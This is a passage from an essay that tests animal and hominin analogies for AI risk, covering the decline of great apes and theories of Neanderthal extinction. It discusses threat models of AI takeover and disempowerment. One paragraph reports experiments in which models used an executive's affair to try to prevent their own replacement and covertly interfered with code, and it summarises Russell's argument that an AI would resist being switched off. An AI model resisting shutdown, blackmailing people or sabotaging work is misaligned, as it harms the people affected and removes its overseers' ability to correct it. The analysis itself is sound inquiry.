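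A slower decline can cause a larger loss if it affects more animals. In an invented example, a company clears an area where 10,000 orangutans live, and 90 per cent of them die. Another 90,000 live in forest that stays standing, and 40 per cent of those disappear. The cleared land loses 9,000 animals and the standing forest loses 36,000.

Forest clearance cannot explain the loss of orangutans from forest that is still standing. The team's press release, iDiv's *Dramatic decline of Bornean orangutans* (2018), lists killing in conflicts with people, poaching, and the capture of babies for the pet trade as the probable main causes. The researchers inferred this from where the losses occurred, since they did not count killings. Other studies support their inference. According to earlier models, orangutans breed so slowly that a population will probably die out if people remove just one adult in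 a hundred each year. A study of killing on Borneo found that people were removing as many as three or four in a hundred.

The idea that apes die because they lose their habitat is so familiar that it can distort reports of this finding. Voigt and colleagues found that logging, deforestation or plantations had *affected* half of Borneo's orangutans. The Leakey Foundation's article begins with the much stronger claim that Borneo lost about half of its orangutans because of changes in land cover.

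Orangutans also cope with damaged forest better than biologists used to think. They walk on the ground more often than expected, and they can eat acacia and oil palm, which were not part of their natural diet. Serge Wich, one of the study's lead researchers, said in iDiv's release that the one thing they can't cope with is the current rate of killing. But forest clearance is still a serious threat. About 10,000 orangutans live in forest earmarked for oil palm, and most of them will die if companies clear it. The researchers expect habitat loss alone to reduce the population by another 45,000 over 35 years.

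### Chimpanzees, hunters and mines

Western chimpanzees, one of four chimpanzee subspecies, declined by 80 per cent between 1990 and 2014, to about 52,800 animals. Degrève, Erazo and colleagues (2026), in *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region*, cite this figure from earlier surveys. A fall of 80 per cent leaves one animal in five, so the halving time is:

T = 24 × ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 10.3 years

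Over the same 24 years, these chimpanzees' range shrank by only 20 per cent. A fifth of the animals were left in four fifths of the area, so their average density had dropped by three quarters. If the only cause had been the complete loss of some areas, the density in the others would have stayed about the same. Hunting did not cause all of the remaining decline, since people can also thin out or break up a forest without clearing it completely. The range figures alone would greatly understate the decline.

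The main threats to western chimpanzees are subsistence farming, poaching and industrial mining. All three affect the Mount Nimba reserve in Guinea, even though the law lets people in only for scientific purposes. Degrève and colleagues mapped signs of chimpanzees and hunters there for a year from August 2022. They recorded 818 signs of chimpanzees, such as nests and droppings, and 83 of hunters, such as snares and empty bullet casings. The chimpanzees mainly used steep ground above 750 metres, where they had some refuge from people. Yet the researchers estimated, using models, that chimpanzees were also most likely to meet hunters on high ground.

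Most of these hunters are after smaller mammals. Law and local custom both forbid killing chimpanzees, although hunters from outside the region may not share the custom. But a snare set for another animal can still injure or kill a chimpanzee.

Mining most resembles the dam in Hawking's story about ants, because a company that wants ore has no interest in the apes living above it. Mining could also do much more harm in future. More than 10 per cent of western chimpanzees live in areas that planners have designated for large infrastructure projects.

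### Ebola and the common cold

Disease can reduce ape populations much faster than farming or hunting. *A review of Gabonese gorillas and their pathogens* (Boundenga, Makouloutou-Nzassi and Ngoubangoye, 2023) reports that Ebola killed about 80 per cent of the gorillas and chimpanzees in the border region of Gabon and the Republic of Congo between 2001 and 2003. In one area of 3,000 square kilometres, searchers found 36 dead gorillas in November and December 2001 alone. Carcasses in a tropical forest rot away within about a month, and searchers found most of the 36 near villages, so hundreds or even thousands of gorillas may have died.

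The western chimpanzees took 24 years to decline by the same percentage. But people probably did not give the apes Ebola. In Gabon, people have caught it from handling dead apes, and Köster and colleagues think people are far less likely to give apes Ebola than airborne viruses. So the Ebola deaths are poor evidence of what a stronger species does to a weaker one.

Respiratory infections are better evidence, because apes seem to catch these from people. They are now the leading cause of death among wild chimpanzees that researchers have accustomed to people. A rhinovirus that is fairly harmless to people can cause a deadly outbreak in chimpanzees. At Mahale Mountains National Park in Tanzania, large outbreaks struck in 2003, 2005 and 2006. Nine infants died, and another nine chimpanzees went missing after the last outbreak. Köster and colleagues note that a human-derived virus was reported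 as the cause of the 2006 outbreak. They caution that conclusive proof of infection by people is generally lacking, partly because few researchers have tested the apes and people of the same area at the same time.

### A mixture of motives

Habitat loss is only one cause of the decline of great apes, but it makes other causes worse. Logging roads let poachers into the forest. Apes whose forest has shrunk wander onto farmland, where they come into conflict with farmers and are more likely to catch human infections.

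People have harmed apes from nearly every motive in the opening table. Companies that clear forest for oil palm harm them out of indifference, as do hunters whose snares catch apes instead of the intended animal. Someone who shoots an ape for meat is also indifferent, since he has nothing against the ape and only wants to use its body. His case is closer to Yudkowsky's line about atoms than the dam or the anthill is. The pet trade is exploitation, because dealers need the baby apes alive. Farmers who kill orangutans to protect their crops are removing competitors. Tourists can harm gorillas by giving them colds, though they probably visit because they like gorillas.

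Nobody knows how many of the deaths each of these motives caused, and the orangutan researchers asked for more studies of why people kill orangutans. The decline of the apes therefore doesn't show how much harm indifference alone can do.

### The gorillas that recovered

Mountain gorillas almost died out in the 1980s, but conservation has since raised their number to around 1,000, according to the website Information Matters. Their recovery is an exception even within their own species, the eastern gorilla, which has declined by more than 70 per cent over 20 years.

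One group of mountain gorillas lives in the Virunga Mountains, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet. Köster and colleagues cite a comparison of two kinds of protection there. Between 1967 and 2008, gorillas that received only conventional conservation declined by 0.7 per cent a year, while habituated gorillas (those accustomed to human presence) increased by 4.1 per cent a year. At those rates over 41 years, 100 conventionally protected gorillas would become 75, while 100 habituated ones would become more than 500.

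The growth required vets to treat the habituated gorillas and staff to monitor them individually and intervene when they needed help. Habituation can also help because the regular presence of tourists and researchers deters poachers, and tourism brings income and training to people who live nearby. Nobody assigned the gorillas at random to one kind of protection or the other, but the gap between the two groups is too large to dismiss easily.

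The visitors who help to pay for all this also bring diseases. Researchers first documented an outbreak of respiratory illness among these gorillas in 1988, in three groups that tourists visited. Another 18 outbreaks followed between 1990 and 2010. During an outbreak in 2012 and 2013, a team tested gorilla droppings for two human respiratory viruses and found them in 12 of 20 samples from sick gorillas, but in none from the 81 gorillas that seemed healthy. Respiratory disease is now the second most common cause of death in mountain gorillas. The number of visitors to the Virunga volcanoes still rose by 82 per cent between 2007 and 2016.

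The recovery is relevant to the idea that even slight concern from an AI would save people if sparing them required little sacrifice. Humans had at least slight concern for the conventionally protected gorillas, but their numbers still declined, and growth required constant attention.

But conservationists have to protect apes from other humans. A government can declare a reserve and still fail to keep hunters out, as happened at Mount Nimba. A single AI with effectively all power would not have this problem, so its slight concern might protect people better than ours has protected apes. If there were many powerful AIs, though, people might need a protector, as Berlin's wood ants did.

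Mountain gorillas remain as dependent on humans as any other apes. They did not negotiate their protection, and they could do nothing if governments found a better use for the mountains or the money ran out. Russell's gorilla problem therefore applies even to the gorillas that humans have treated best.

### Would an AI conserve people?

Some people hope that an AI would look after humanity as conservationists look after endangered species. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to this hope in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page that accompanies their book on AI and human extinction, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main reply is that an AI will probably have strange and complicated desires. They see no reason to expect these to include a wish to preserve nature, since that wish is a peculiarity of humans.

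In their second reply, they suppose that an AI does acquire a humanlike urge to conserve. They point out that people mostly protect the parts of nature that appeal to them for other reasons. Pandas have passionate defenders, but the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog had hardly any and died out. Many people would be glad if the mosquitoes that carry malaria went extinct.

Even if people chose to keep a species, they might change it. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of screwworm flies, whose larvae eat living animals and cause them terrible pain. With the right technology, people might well alter the flies to do less harm, and many would think this an improvement. An AI might likewise find some human states of mind abhorrent and breed people who had no loneliness, or no music.

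The history of apes supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point about selectivity. The habituated gorillas of the Virunga Mountains have their own vets, while earwigs have never had such care. Conservationists have also changed these gorillas a little, by making naturally elusive animals indifferent to people who come to look at them. This is a much smaller change than editing out loneliness, but they made it partly for the visitors' benefit.

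Selective conservation still protects the species that are selected. To an AI, humans might be more like pandas than earwigs, because humans built it and wrote much of what it learned from. Kokotajlo's zoo depends on something like this, since an AI that kept people for scientific purposes would have to find them interesting. Yudkowsky and Soares's second reply therefore works better against the hope that people would flourish than against the hope that some would survive.

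If their main reply is right, both hopes fail, but the reply depends on what training does to an AI's desires, and the ape analogy provides no evidence about that. Human concern for apes shows that a dominant species can care about a weaker one. Humans are again the only example, so it does not show that such concern is common among minds in general.

### Which abilities make the difference?

A 2026 essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus objects to the gorilla comparison. The writer had grown tired of podcast guests who ask listeners to imagine being the animal before anyone has explained what "intelligence" means. He argues that the comparison helps listeners picture helplessness but does not establish which abilities would put people in the gorilla's position. To establish that, one has to identify what a machine can do and then explain how doing it would give the machine power over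 people who may resist.

He also objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity. He thinks people move too easily from the claim that a machine is better at some task to the claim that it is smarter in general, and then to the claim that it will pursue a future of its own choosing, when each step needs its own argument.

Russell had answered part of this in a 2019 article based on a chapter of his book, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He responds to the claim that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Chimpanzees, he replies, probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By the sceptics' reasoning, humans would then not be smarter than chimpanzees, but this does little to help chimpanzees, because humans can be the stronger party without being better at everything.

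The AI still has to be better at something, and Russell's gorilla example doesn't show what. Bostrom's working definition, which the essay cites, treats intelligence as roughly the ability to find effective means to an end. Carlsmith's first premise is more specific and includes planning and an understanding of power. Researchers can test for each of these abilities separately, without relying on the comparison with gorillas.

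An AI's abilities harm people only if it uses them, so the argument also needs a reason for an AI to act against people. Russell offers one in his reply to people who say we can always switch a machine off. He argues that a superintelligent machine would prevent this because it could not achieve its objective once it was off. It would not need feelings, such as a fear of death, to do so.

The essay agrees that this argument deserves an answer, but points out that the argument assumes a system that already pursues a goal. It does not establish that any actual model has a stable goal or could defeat every attempt to constrain it. The essay discusses experiments by the AI company Anthropic from June 2025, in which models played a role in fictional companies. Some used information about an executive's affair to try to prevent their own replacement. The researchers had deliberately limited the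 options so that the models had to choose between failing and doing harm. A follow-up in July 2026 found other failures in simulations, including covert interference with code. These results show that models will sometimes act against their operators under test conditions, but not how often this would happen elsewhere or that it would end in human extinction.

The objection works against anyone whose whole argument is the gorilla analogy. It is weaker against Bostrom, Russell and Carlsmith, who all give reasons that don't depend on apes. The apes' history also makes the missing step easier to see. Humans overpowered orangutans with guns, roads and capture for trade, not in a contest of intelligence. They also cleared forest to supply buyers around the world, most of whom had never seen an orangutan. This history leaves open how much of that power comes from intelligence and how much from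 large numbers of people working together.

### What carries over to AI

Some causes of the apes' decline have no counterpart in AI. An AI would not spread colds to people or trade their babies as pets. But it might clear land that people need, or kill people who interfered with its work, as farmers kill orangutans. Land clearance caused only a small part of Borneo's loss of more than 100,000 orangutans, so that total is a poor guide to what indifference would do to people. If an AI ever built over most of the Earth, a better guide would be the rate of decline on cleared land, which was the steepest on the island.

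The apes declined at very different speeds:

| Population | Decline | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas and chimpanzees on the Gabon–Congo border | About 80% | 2001 to 2003 | About 1 year |
| Western chimpanzees | 80% | 1990 to 2014 | 10.3 years |
| Eastern gorillas | More than 70% | 20 years | Under 12 years |
| Bornean orangutans | More than 60% | 1950 to 2010 | Under 46 years |
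| All chimpanzees | 70 to 83% | About 1900 to 2020 | About 47 to 69 years |

The last three rows use population figures from Köster and colleagues. The early figure for all chimpanzees, about 1 million, is a rough estimate. Excluding the Ebola outbreak, which humans probably did not cause, the halving times range from about a decade to most of a human lifetime, whereas Yudkowsky's imaginary AI needs about a week to acquire its tools.

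Although the harm was slow, people did not notice it in time. In 2018, Voigt and colleagues showed that Borneo had had more orangutans than earlier estimates suggested, and that they were disappearing faster than researchers had thought, even though conservationists had been working on the island for nearly 50 years. People would notice their own deaths much sooner than they noticed the orangutans', but noticing would help only if they could still respond.

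All seven species of great ape are still alive. The orangutan researchers thought the Bornean species was unlikely to die out soon, because populations in parts of Malaysian Borneo and in the larger Indonesian national parks seemed fairly safe. Apes are therefore a better precedent for disempowerment and mass death than for extinction. But if humanity declined by the same percentage as the western chimpanzees, its population would fall by more than 6 billion, to about 1.6 billion.

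The survivors often live in small, isolated groups. Only 38 of Borneo's 64 separate orangutan groups have more than 100 members, which biologists treat as the minimum for a viable population. Chimpanzees have disappeared from 4 of the 25 countries where they used to live. The Tapanuli orangutan of Sumatra numbered around 800 in 2017, when biologists described it as a species. Biologists expect it to decline by 83 per cent over three generations.

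## Neanderthals and other extinct humans

Neanderthals were much closer to modern humans in mental ability than any living ape is. They lived in Europe and western Asia for about 400,000 years, made sophisticated tools, buried their dead and wore jewellery of feathers and shells. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, soon after *Homo sapiens* spread across Europe. People who find the second species argument convincing may be tempted to see this as its best example.

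Nick Bostrom used the Neanderthal analogy in a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes. He asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals hadn't "flicked the off switch to humanity", since they had reasons to. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this. His answer implies that the Neanderthals lost a contest with humans because humans planned better. Another writer made a similar assumption in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), which gives violent suppression as an example of how power changes hands and says this is what "we presumably did to the Neanderthals". Archaeologists have not established that the Neanderthals lost such a contest or that humans violently suppressed them.

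### An argument about violence and trade

Neanderthals also came up in July 2024, in the comments on Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. Matthew Barnett explained there why he worried less than most about a violent AI takeover. He argued that war uses up resources and an AI that lost one might be shut down, whereas an AI that sold its services lawfully could buy a huge number of paperclips without fighting. There would also be many AIs, and he saw no strong reason for them all to unite against humans. He thought a future war would more likely set one coalition of humans and AIs against another.

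Erich Grunewald replied that all of this was also true of *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals. Violence brought losses and risks, peaceful trade might have avoided those risks, and no single human controlled everything. The Neanderthals still went extinct, and he thought this was largely because of what modern humans did. He considered the analogy imperfect and only one reason among several, but saw two parallels with AI. AIs might compete with people for land and energy, and their population might be larger than ours and grow faster.

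In reply, Barnett accepted that a less intelligent population *sometimes* dies out when it lives beside a more intelligent one. He had meant to dispute only the claim that this happens *by default* unless the two share values. He also thought the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent was rather weak.

Barnett's distinction is sound, and one extinction can't establish what happens by default. But Barnett's original argument gives reasons only against violent takeover, and Grunewald's example may not have been violent. If the Neanderthals disappeared without much violence, as several explanations below suggest, reasons to avoid violence would not have protected them. Barnett said that a lawful, peaceful takeover by AIs did not seem very bad to him. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, feared that AIs which had taken over peacefully might later decide that people used too many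 resources, reduce their rights by legitimate means, and leave a small population in something like a nature reserve.

Nobody knows whether Neanderthals and modern humans traded with each other. The economists Richard Horan, Erwin Bulte and Jason Shogren proposed in 2005 that trade *among* modern humans gave them an advantage over Neanderthals. If so, the gains from trade went to modern humans and did Neanderthals no good. AIs could likewise trade mostly with one another.

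### When the two populations met

Modern humans entered Neanderthal territory more than once. They had reached the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, by 120,000 years ago and may have lived near Neanderthals there for tens of thousands of years. The migration that led to today's non-African populations came later, and modern humans were in northwestern Europe by about 47,000 years ago.

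Most estimates say the Neanderthals died out between 41,000 and 38,000 years ago. Some groups may have lasted longer. Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* (2026) describes small groups in southern Spain about 37,000 years ago, and there are hints of survivors in the Urals a few thousand years after that. These dates are close to the limit of radiocarbon dating, and a little modern carbon in a bone can make it look younger than it is.

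How long the two overlapped depends on the region:

| Region | Estimated overlap |
|---|---|
| Levant | Possibly tens of thousands of years |
| Europe and the Levant, final period | 10,000 to 15,000 years |
| Europe alone, shortest estimates | 5,000 to 6,000 years |
| Western Europe | A few thousand years |
| Belgium | Perhaps none |

Neanderthals and modern humans could have lived on the same continent at the same time without meeting. Researchers at the University of Cologne simulated both populations on the Iberian Peninsula between 50,000 and 38,000 years ago, and in most runs the two groups never met, according to Archaeology Magazine.

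Neanderthals and modern humans certainly met somewhere, because they had children together. Two genetic studies from December 2024 narrowed down when, using the lengths of the pieces of Neanderthal DNA that people inherited. A child with one Neanderthal parent inherits whole Neanderthal chromosomes, which break into shorter pieces as they pass down the generations. Longer pieces therefore mean a more recent Neanderthal ancestor.

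Leonardo Iasi and colleagues catalogued pieces of Neanderthal DNA in more than 300 genomes from the past 50,000 years. They concluded that nearly all the Neanderthal DNA in people today came from one period of interbreeding, between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. Arev Sümer and colleagues sequenced some of the oldest known modern human genomes, from people who lived about 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia. These people had the same Neanderthal ancestry as non-Africans today, and the researchers dated the interbreeding to between 49,000 and 45,000 years ago. So for up to 7,000 years, Neanderthals and modern humans at least sometimes had children together, and some of those children had children of their own. Researchers can't tell from the DNA whether the parents met peacefully.

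### Small numbers and bad luck

The simplest explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction is that there were few of them. Estimates of their total population range from 5,000 to 70,000, and small populations can die out on their own, without modern humans playing any part. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) tested whether small population size alone could have caused the extinction.

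The researchers used software that conservation biologists use for endangered animals. It simulates each individual year by year, with births, deaths and the sex of each child determined by chance. They gave the simulated Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers, so that the result couldn't depend on Neanderthals being inferior. They simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years, ten times for each setting.

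Inbreeding alone did little damage. At levels of harmful genes found in living people, only populations of 50 were at risk. The Allee effect, the tendency of some populations to breed more slowly when they are sparse, mattered far more. People in a thin population have trouble finding mates, hunting partners and help with children. The researchers modelled only the effect on births:

Share of women giving birth each year = p × N / (N + A)

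Here N is the population, p is the share of women who would give birth each year if low numbers did not reduce births, and A is the population at which births would fall to half their normal rate. In the model, p is about a third, or one birth every three years. For a population of 1,000, all ten runs ended in extinction when A was 301. The formula then gives 0.33 × 1,000 / 1,301, or about 0.25, which is one birth every four years. At a gap of 3.6 years, survival depended on chance. Hunter-gatherers today have average gaps of 2.3 to 5.4 years, so an ordinary change in the time between births would have been enough to cause extinction.

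Nobody has measured A for Neanderthals or for living humans. The model shows that a plausible slowdown in births could have driven the Neanderthals extinct, but we don't know that they had one. Another difficulty is that Neanderthal populations had been small for hundreds of thousands of years. Vaesen and colleagues answer that a small population can survive many local losses before a long run of bad luck wipes it out. They add that modern humans could have hastened the extinction merely by settling between Neanderthal groups and making it harder for them to reach one another.

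Genetic findings from 2026 partly support this. Cosimo Posth and colleagues, in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, studied mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child. They found that a single lineage from southwestern France replaced the other European lineages about 65,000 years ago. Posth told Live Science that groups farther north had probably died out in the cold, long before modern humans settled in Europe. He also thought low genetic diversity had left the later Neanderthals less able to survive disruption.

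A study of nuclear DNA, which comes from both parents, gives a less gloomy picture. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) analysed genetic data from 27 late Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France. They found no sign of the mating between close relatives seen in Neanderthals from Siberia's Altai Mountains, and harmful mutations had not built up over time. These Neanderthals seem to have lived in larger or better-connected groups, which is evidence against slow genetic decay. The findings don't rule out a late fall in births, which could have happened too quickly to leave much trace in their genomes.

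### Migration without any advantage

Modern humans could also have replaced Neanderthals without being better at anything. In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) imagined two regions, with Neanderthal bands in Europe and the Levant and modern human bands in Africa. At each step, one band dies out, and a copy of another band from the same region, chosen at random regardless of species, takes its place. Occasionally a band from Africa arrives in Europe, where it has the same chance of being copied as the bands already there.

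If migration runs only from Africa to Europe, Neanderthals always die out eventually, because new migrants can re-establish modern humans in Europe after they disappear there, but no Neanderthals would be left to return. If Europe has room for 100 bands, a newly settled modern band has only about a one in a hundred chance that its descendants will take over the whole region. But migrants keep coming, so the descendants of one band eventually do.

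Kolodny and Feldman then checked whether this random process fits the dates. They assumed that the two species coexisted for 12,000 years and ran 500 simulations for each population size. If Europe held 5,000 people in bands of 50, the data would contradict the model only if a territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years. The model fits the dates for most plausible values, but they present it as a baseline for testing other explanations and don't deny that modern humans may have had an advantage. They assume that the two species needed the same places to live, since otherwise a band of one species couldn't replace a band of the other.

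This model is the most interesting of the four for AI, because it doesn't assume a superior mind, as the second species argument does. Suppose that firms fill each vacant job at random with a person or an AI, that new AIs keep arriving, and that a job never goes back to a person once the last human has left that trade. Over time AIs would end up with the jobs even if they were no better at them. But employers don't fill jobs at random. People also don't die when they lose a job, so the model is a parallel for disempowerment more than for extinction.

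### Competition and climate

The climate scientist Axel Timmermann reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020). He simulated Neanderthals and modern humans spreading across a glacial landscape as temperature, rainfall and vegetation changed. In the simulation, the two species ate the same food and a small fraction interbred. He could switch each process on or off and compare the result with the archaeological record.

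Abrupt climate changes were not a major cause of the Neanderthals' extinction, though they mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe. Interbreeding made only a small difference. Timmermann could simulate a realistic extinction only when he made modern humans considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food, according to the abstract reproduced by Dispatches from Turtle Island (2020). In a statement from the IBS Center for Climate Physics, where he works, he called the Neanderthals' extinction the first major one that our species caused.

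That claim is stronger than the evidence allows. SelfAwarePatterns' *Maybe we wiped Neanderthals out after all* (2020) notes that a model is only as good as its assumptions. Timmermann's equations describe the average growth and spread of populations, so they leave little room for the lucky and unlucky bands that produce Kolodny and Feldman's result. Because Timmermann's model largely excludes chance, some other factor has to explain why one side won.

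A newer study gives less weight to both climate and modern human superiority. RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales* (2026) describes how Marco Vidal-Cordasco, Guillermo Rodríguez-Gómez and Ana Marín-Arroyo reconstructed the food available in Europe from 55,000 to 27,000 years ago, in steps of a thousand years. They estimated how many plant-eating animals each area could support and how many other predators would take, then simulated human groups living on the rest. In their 15,520 runs, according to *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction*, climate rarely drove the Neanderthals to extinction unless the incoming modern population grew large. An earlier version of the work, *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*, reports that the arrival of modern humans made extinction more likely even if they had no selective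 advantage. The most important factor was whether groups could stay connected. Neanderthals had recovered from hard times before, but now modern humans were living in the places where they might have recovered.

*Climate Change Helped Drive Homo sapiens’ Cousins Extinct* (Zimmer) describes a study of nearly 3,000 archaeological records, which found that sharp cooling contributed to the extinction of three human species, including the Neanderthals. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other results, because a cold spell could have shrunk the population, and newcomers could then have kept it from recovering.

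### Absorption through interbreeding

The gentlest explanation is that Neanderthals married into the larger population, if "married" is the right word. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, worked out how long this would take. They start with groups that have only Neanderthal versions of a gene. At intervals, a few modern humans join and replace the same number of residents, and everyone interbreeds without any gene giving an advantage. If newcomers make up a fraction x of the breeding population each time, the share of Neanderthal gene versions left after j rounds is:

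q = (1 − x)^j

If a group with 30 breeding adults gains two newcomers per round, x is 2/30. After ten rounds, half of the Neanderthal gene versions are gone. After 77 rounds, about half a per cent are left, and 99 per cent of individuals carry two modern versions of any given gene. With 150 years between rounds, 77 rounds take about 11,500 years. The researchers found that 0.8 to 8 per cent newcomers per round could complete the process in 10,000 to 30,000 years, depending on how often they came.

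The arithmetic is sound, but the model assumes an endless supply of modern humans, and it predicts that the last Neanderthals had mostly modern human DNA. Yet Amadei and colleagues acknowledge that a late Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia had only about 2 per cent modern human ancestry, less than one from the Altai who had lived some 80,000 years earlier. They suggest that such individuals came from isolated groups that had escaped the mixing. That became harder to believe in 2026, when Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no recent modern human ancestry in the late Neanderthals of Belgium and France either. More isolated groups could explain this too, but each additional one makes the explanation less likely. Interbreeding certainly happened, but it probably wasn't the main reason that Neanderthals disappeared.

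### What would tell the explanations apart

The four models are hard to separate because each can end with Neanderthals gone at about the right time. They differ in what should have happened on the way:

- **Small numbers:** Neanderthal groups should have become sparser and less connected, even in places that modern humans hadn't reached.
- **Migration alone:** Territories should have changed hands in both directions, with no consistent difference in how well the two species lived.
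- **Competition:** Neanderthals should have declined soon after modern humans arrived in each region, and the newcomers' camps should show that they got more food from the same land.
- **Absorption:** Neanderthal genomes should contain more and more modern human DNA towards the end.

Climate would leave a different pattern again, with Neanderthals disappearing during cold spells whether or not modern humans were nearby.

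Genomes have already weakened the case that Neanderthals were absorbed into modern human populations. According to The Insider's *Почти все поздние неандертальцы были потомками одной небольшой группы* (2026), the study of mitochondrial DNA also estimated that the Neanderthal breeding population began to fall sharply about 45,000 years ago and reached its lowest point around 42,000 years ago. Modern humans were spreading through Europe at the time, so they probably contributed to the decline. But the timing fits competition for food, random replacement and the breaking of links between Neanderthal groups about equally well. Better dates for the last Neanderthals and first modern humans in each valley, and more nuclear genomes from the Neanderthals' final 3,000 years, would help distinguish between these explanations.

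### Violence and disease

None of the four models depends on killing. In *Living on the edge* (2019), a model of Neanderthal births and deaths, Degioanni and colleagues cut adult survival by 10 per cent to represent violence, and the whole population suddenly died out. They still doubted that violence caused the extinction, because Neanderthals lived so far apart that fighting could have destroyed local groups but not every group across their range. They doubted disease for the same reason, and because an epidemic that cut infant survival by 10 per cent would have ended the Neanderthals much faster than the archaeological record suggests.

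In the same model, though, a fall of less than 1.5 per cent in the survival of the youngest children was enough to cause extinction within 2,000 years, and a fall of 0.4 per cent was enough to cause it in about 10,000. Modern humans could have caused a fall this small by taking some of the best hunting grounds, and neither group would necessarily have noticed.

Even cut marks on bones don't establish a motive. At Goyet in Belgium, someone seems to have butchered and eaten several Neanderthals, who had apparently come from outside the area. Other Neanderthals are more likely to have done this than modern humans, because dates for bone tools suggest that modern humans hadn't yet reached Belgium. Wounds on bones from other sites might show that one person attacked another, but they couldn't show that a species was trying to remove its competitors.

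### Denisovans and the small people of Flores

We know far more about Neanderthals than about any other extinct hominins, the members of the human lineage since it split from the chimpanzee lineage. Geneticists identified one such group, the Denisovans, in 2010 from DNA in a finger bone from a Siberian cave. A rib from the Tibetan Plateau shows that some were alive between 48,000 and 32,000 years ago, and in 2025 researchers linked a large skull from Harbin in China to them. Denisovans had children with modern humans, and some people in New Guinea and the Philippines inherit several per cent of their DNA from Denisovans. Researchers still have too few fossils to date the group's disappearance in any region, let alone explain it.

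*Homo floresiensis* stood about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. Its bones at Liang Bua cave are at least 60,000 years old, and its most recent stone tools there are about 50,000 years old. In December 2025 Michael Gagan and colleagues used a stalagmite from a nearby cave to reconstruct past rainfall and found that the area had become much drier by about 61,000 years ago, around when the dwarf elephants that *H. floresiensis* hunted were declining. The earliest evidence of modern humans at Liang Bua is about 46,000 years old. They might have reached the island earlier and met the last survivors, but nobody has found evidence that they did, so it would be unwise to cite *H. floresiensis* as a species that a more intelligent one wiped out.

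### Close in mind, distant as evidence

Neanderthals could probably plan, speak and understand a threat to some degree, and they died out anyway. Their extinction is a good reason not to treat human-level intelligence as a guarantee of survival. This is the main advantage of the Neanderthal analogy over the ant and ape analogies, which are open to the objection that humans are safe because they can do these things and gorillas can't, or not nearly as well.

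The closeness also makes the case less useful, because the second species argument depends on a gap in ability and researchers disagree about whether there was one that mattered. Bostrom's explanation for the missing off switch may be wrong for the same reason. If Kolodny and Feldman are right, modern humans didn't outwit the Neanderthals, and there was no plan for the Neanderthals to foresee and no particular opponent for them to switch off.

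In Bartha's terms, the Neanderthal analogy lacks a link within its source, because we know that a possibly more capable population arrived and another disappeared, but not that the capability caused the disappearance. Researchers studying apes can at least count snares and nests, but for Neanderthals they have to choose between simulations whose results mostly reflect the assumptions built into them.

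### Would merging with machines be a kind of survival?

Most people whose ancestors come from outside Africa have 1 or 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA. Different people inherited different pieces, so humanity as a whole carries much more of the Neanderthal genome than any one person does. Some people hope that humanity might survive AI in a similar way. Barnett suggested that merging with AIs may be our best hope in the long run, "perhaps like the Neanderthals". Sam Altman warned of conflict between two species and, in the same passage, called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He thought it could involve electrodes in the brain or just becoming very close friends with a chatbot.

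Interbreeding with Neanderthals is a weak analogy for merging with AI. Neanderthals and modern humans could have children together, without anyone designing the mixture, because they had shared an ancestor a few hundred thousand years earlier. A child with one Neanderthal parent needed care, and presumably got it from people who regarded the child as their own. People and AIs share no such biology, so a friendship with a chatbot produces no descendants. Someone would have to invent each way of joining people and AIs, and then decide that the human part was worth keeping. An AI could later drop that part if it slowed the system down.

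Training may be a closer parallel, since AI models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Some human habits of thought might last in them after people had gone, but that would preserve only human culture.

Absorption preserved little of the Neanderthals. Iasi and colleagues found that natural selection removed much of their DNA from the mixed population soon after the interbreeding, although it favoured a few useful pieces. No Neanderthal community, language or way of life survived. Few people would consider humanity saved if, in 40,000 years, 2 per cent of some machine's design came from humans.

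### Motive, speed and survival for the Neanderthals

We don't know what motives modern humans had toward Neanderthals. They may have hated them, loved them, avoided them or rarely seen them, and probably did all of these at different times and places. Most explanations of the extinction don't require anyone to have wished the Neanderthals harm, so the case fits the indifference model, but it fits rivalry over food equally well. Using it as an example of either means assuming the motive.

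The speed of the decline is easier to estimate, though only roughly. If the population fell from between 5,000 and 70,000 to a single band of 50 over 5,000 to 15,000 years, it would have halved every 500 to 2,300 years or so, compared with every 10 years for western chimpanzees. Even at the faster rate, a Neanderthal who lived for 30 years would have seen the population fall by only about 4 per cent, or two people in a band of 50. The real decline must have been more uneven, and some bands surely died out suddenly, but hardly anyone could have known that the species was dying out. AI has advanced far too quickly for this pace to be a useful forecast, though people could also miss a gradual loss of control if each step looked ordinary.

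The Neanderthals went extinct as a people, though they make up a small part of everyone's ancestry. Unlike the apes, they are a precedent for the complete disappearance of a population with minds much like ours.

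## The Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru

The Spanish conquests in the Americas produced many written accounts, mostly by the winning side, whereas the Neanderthals left no account of how they lost Europe.

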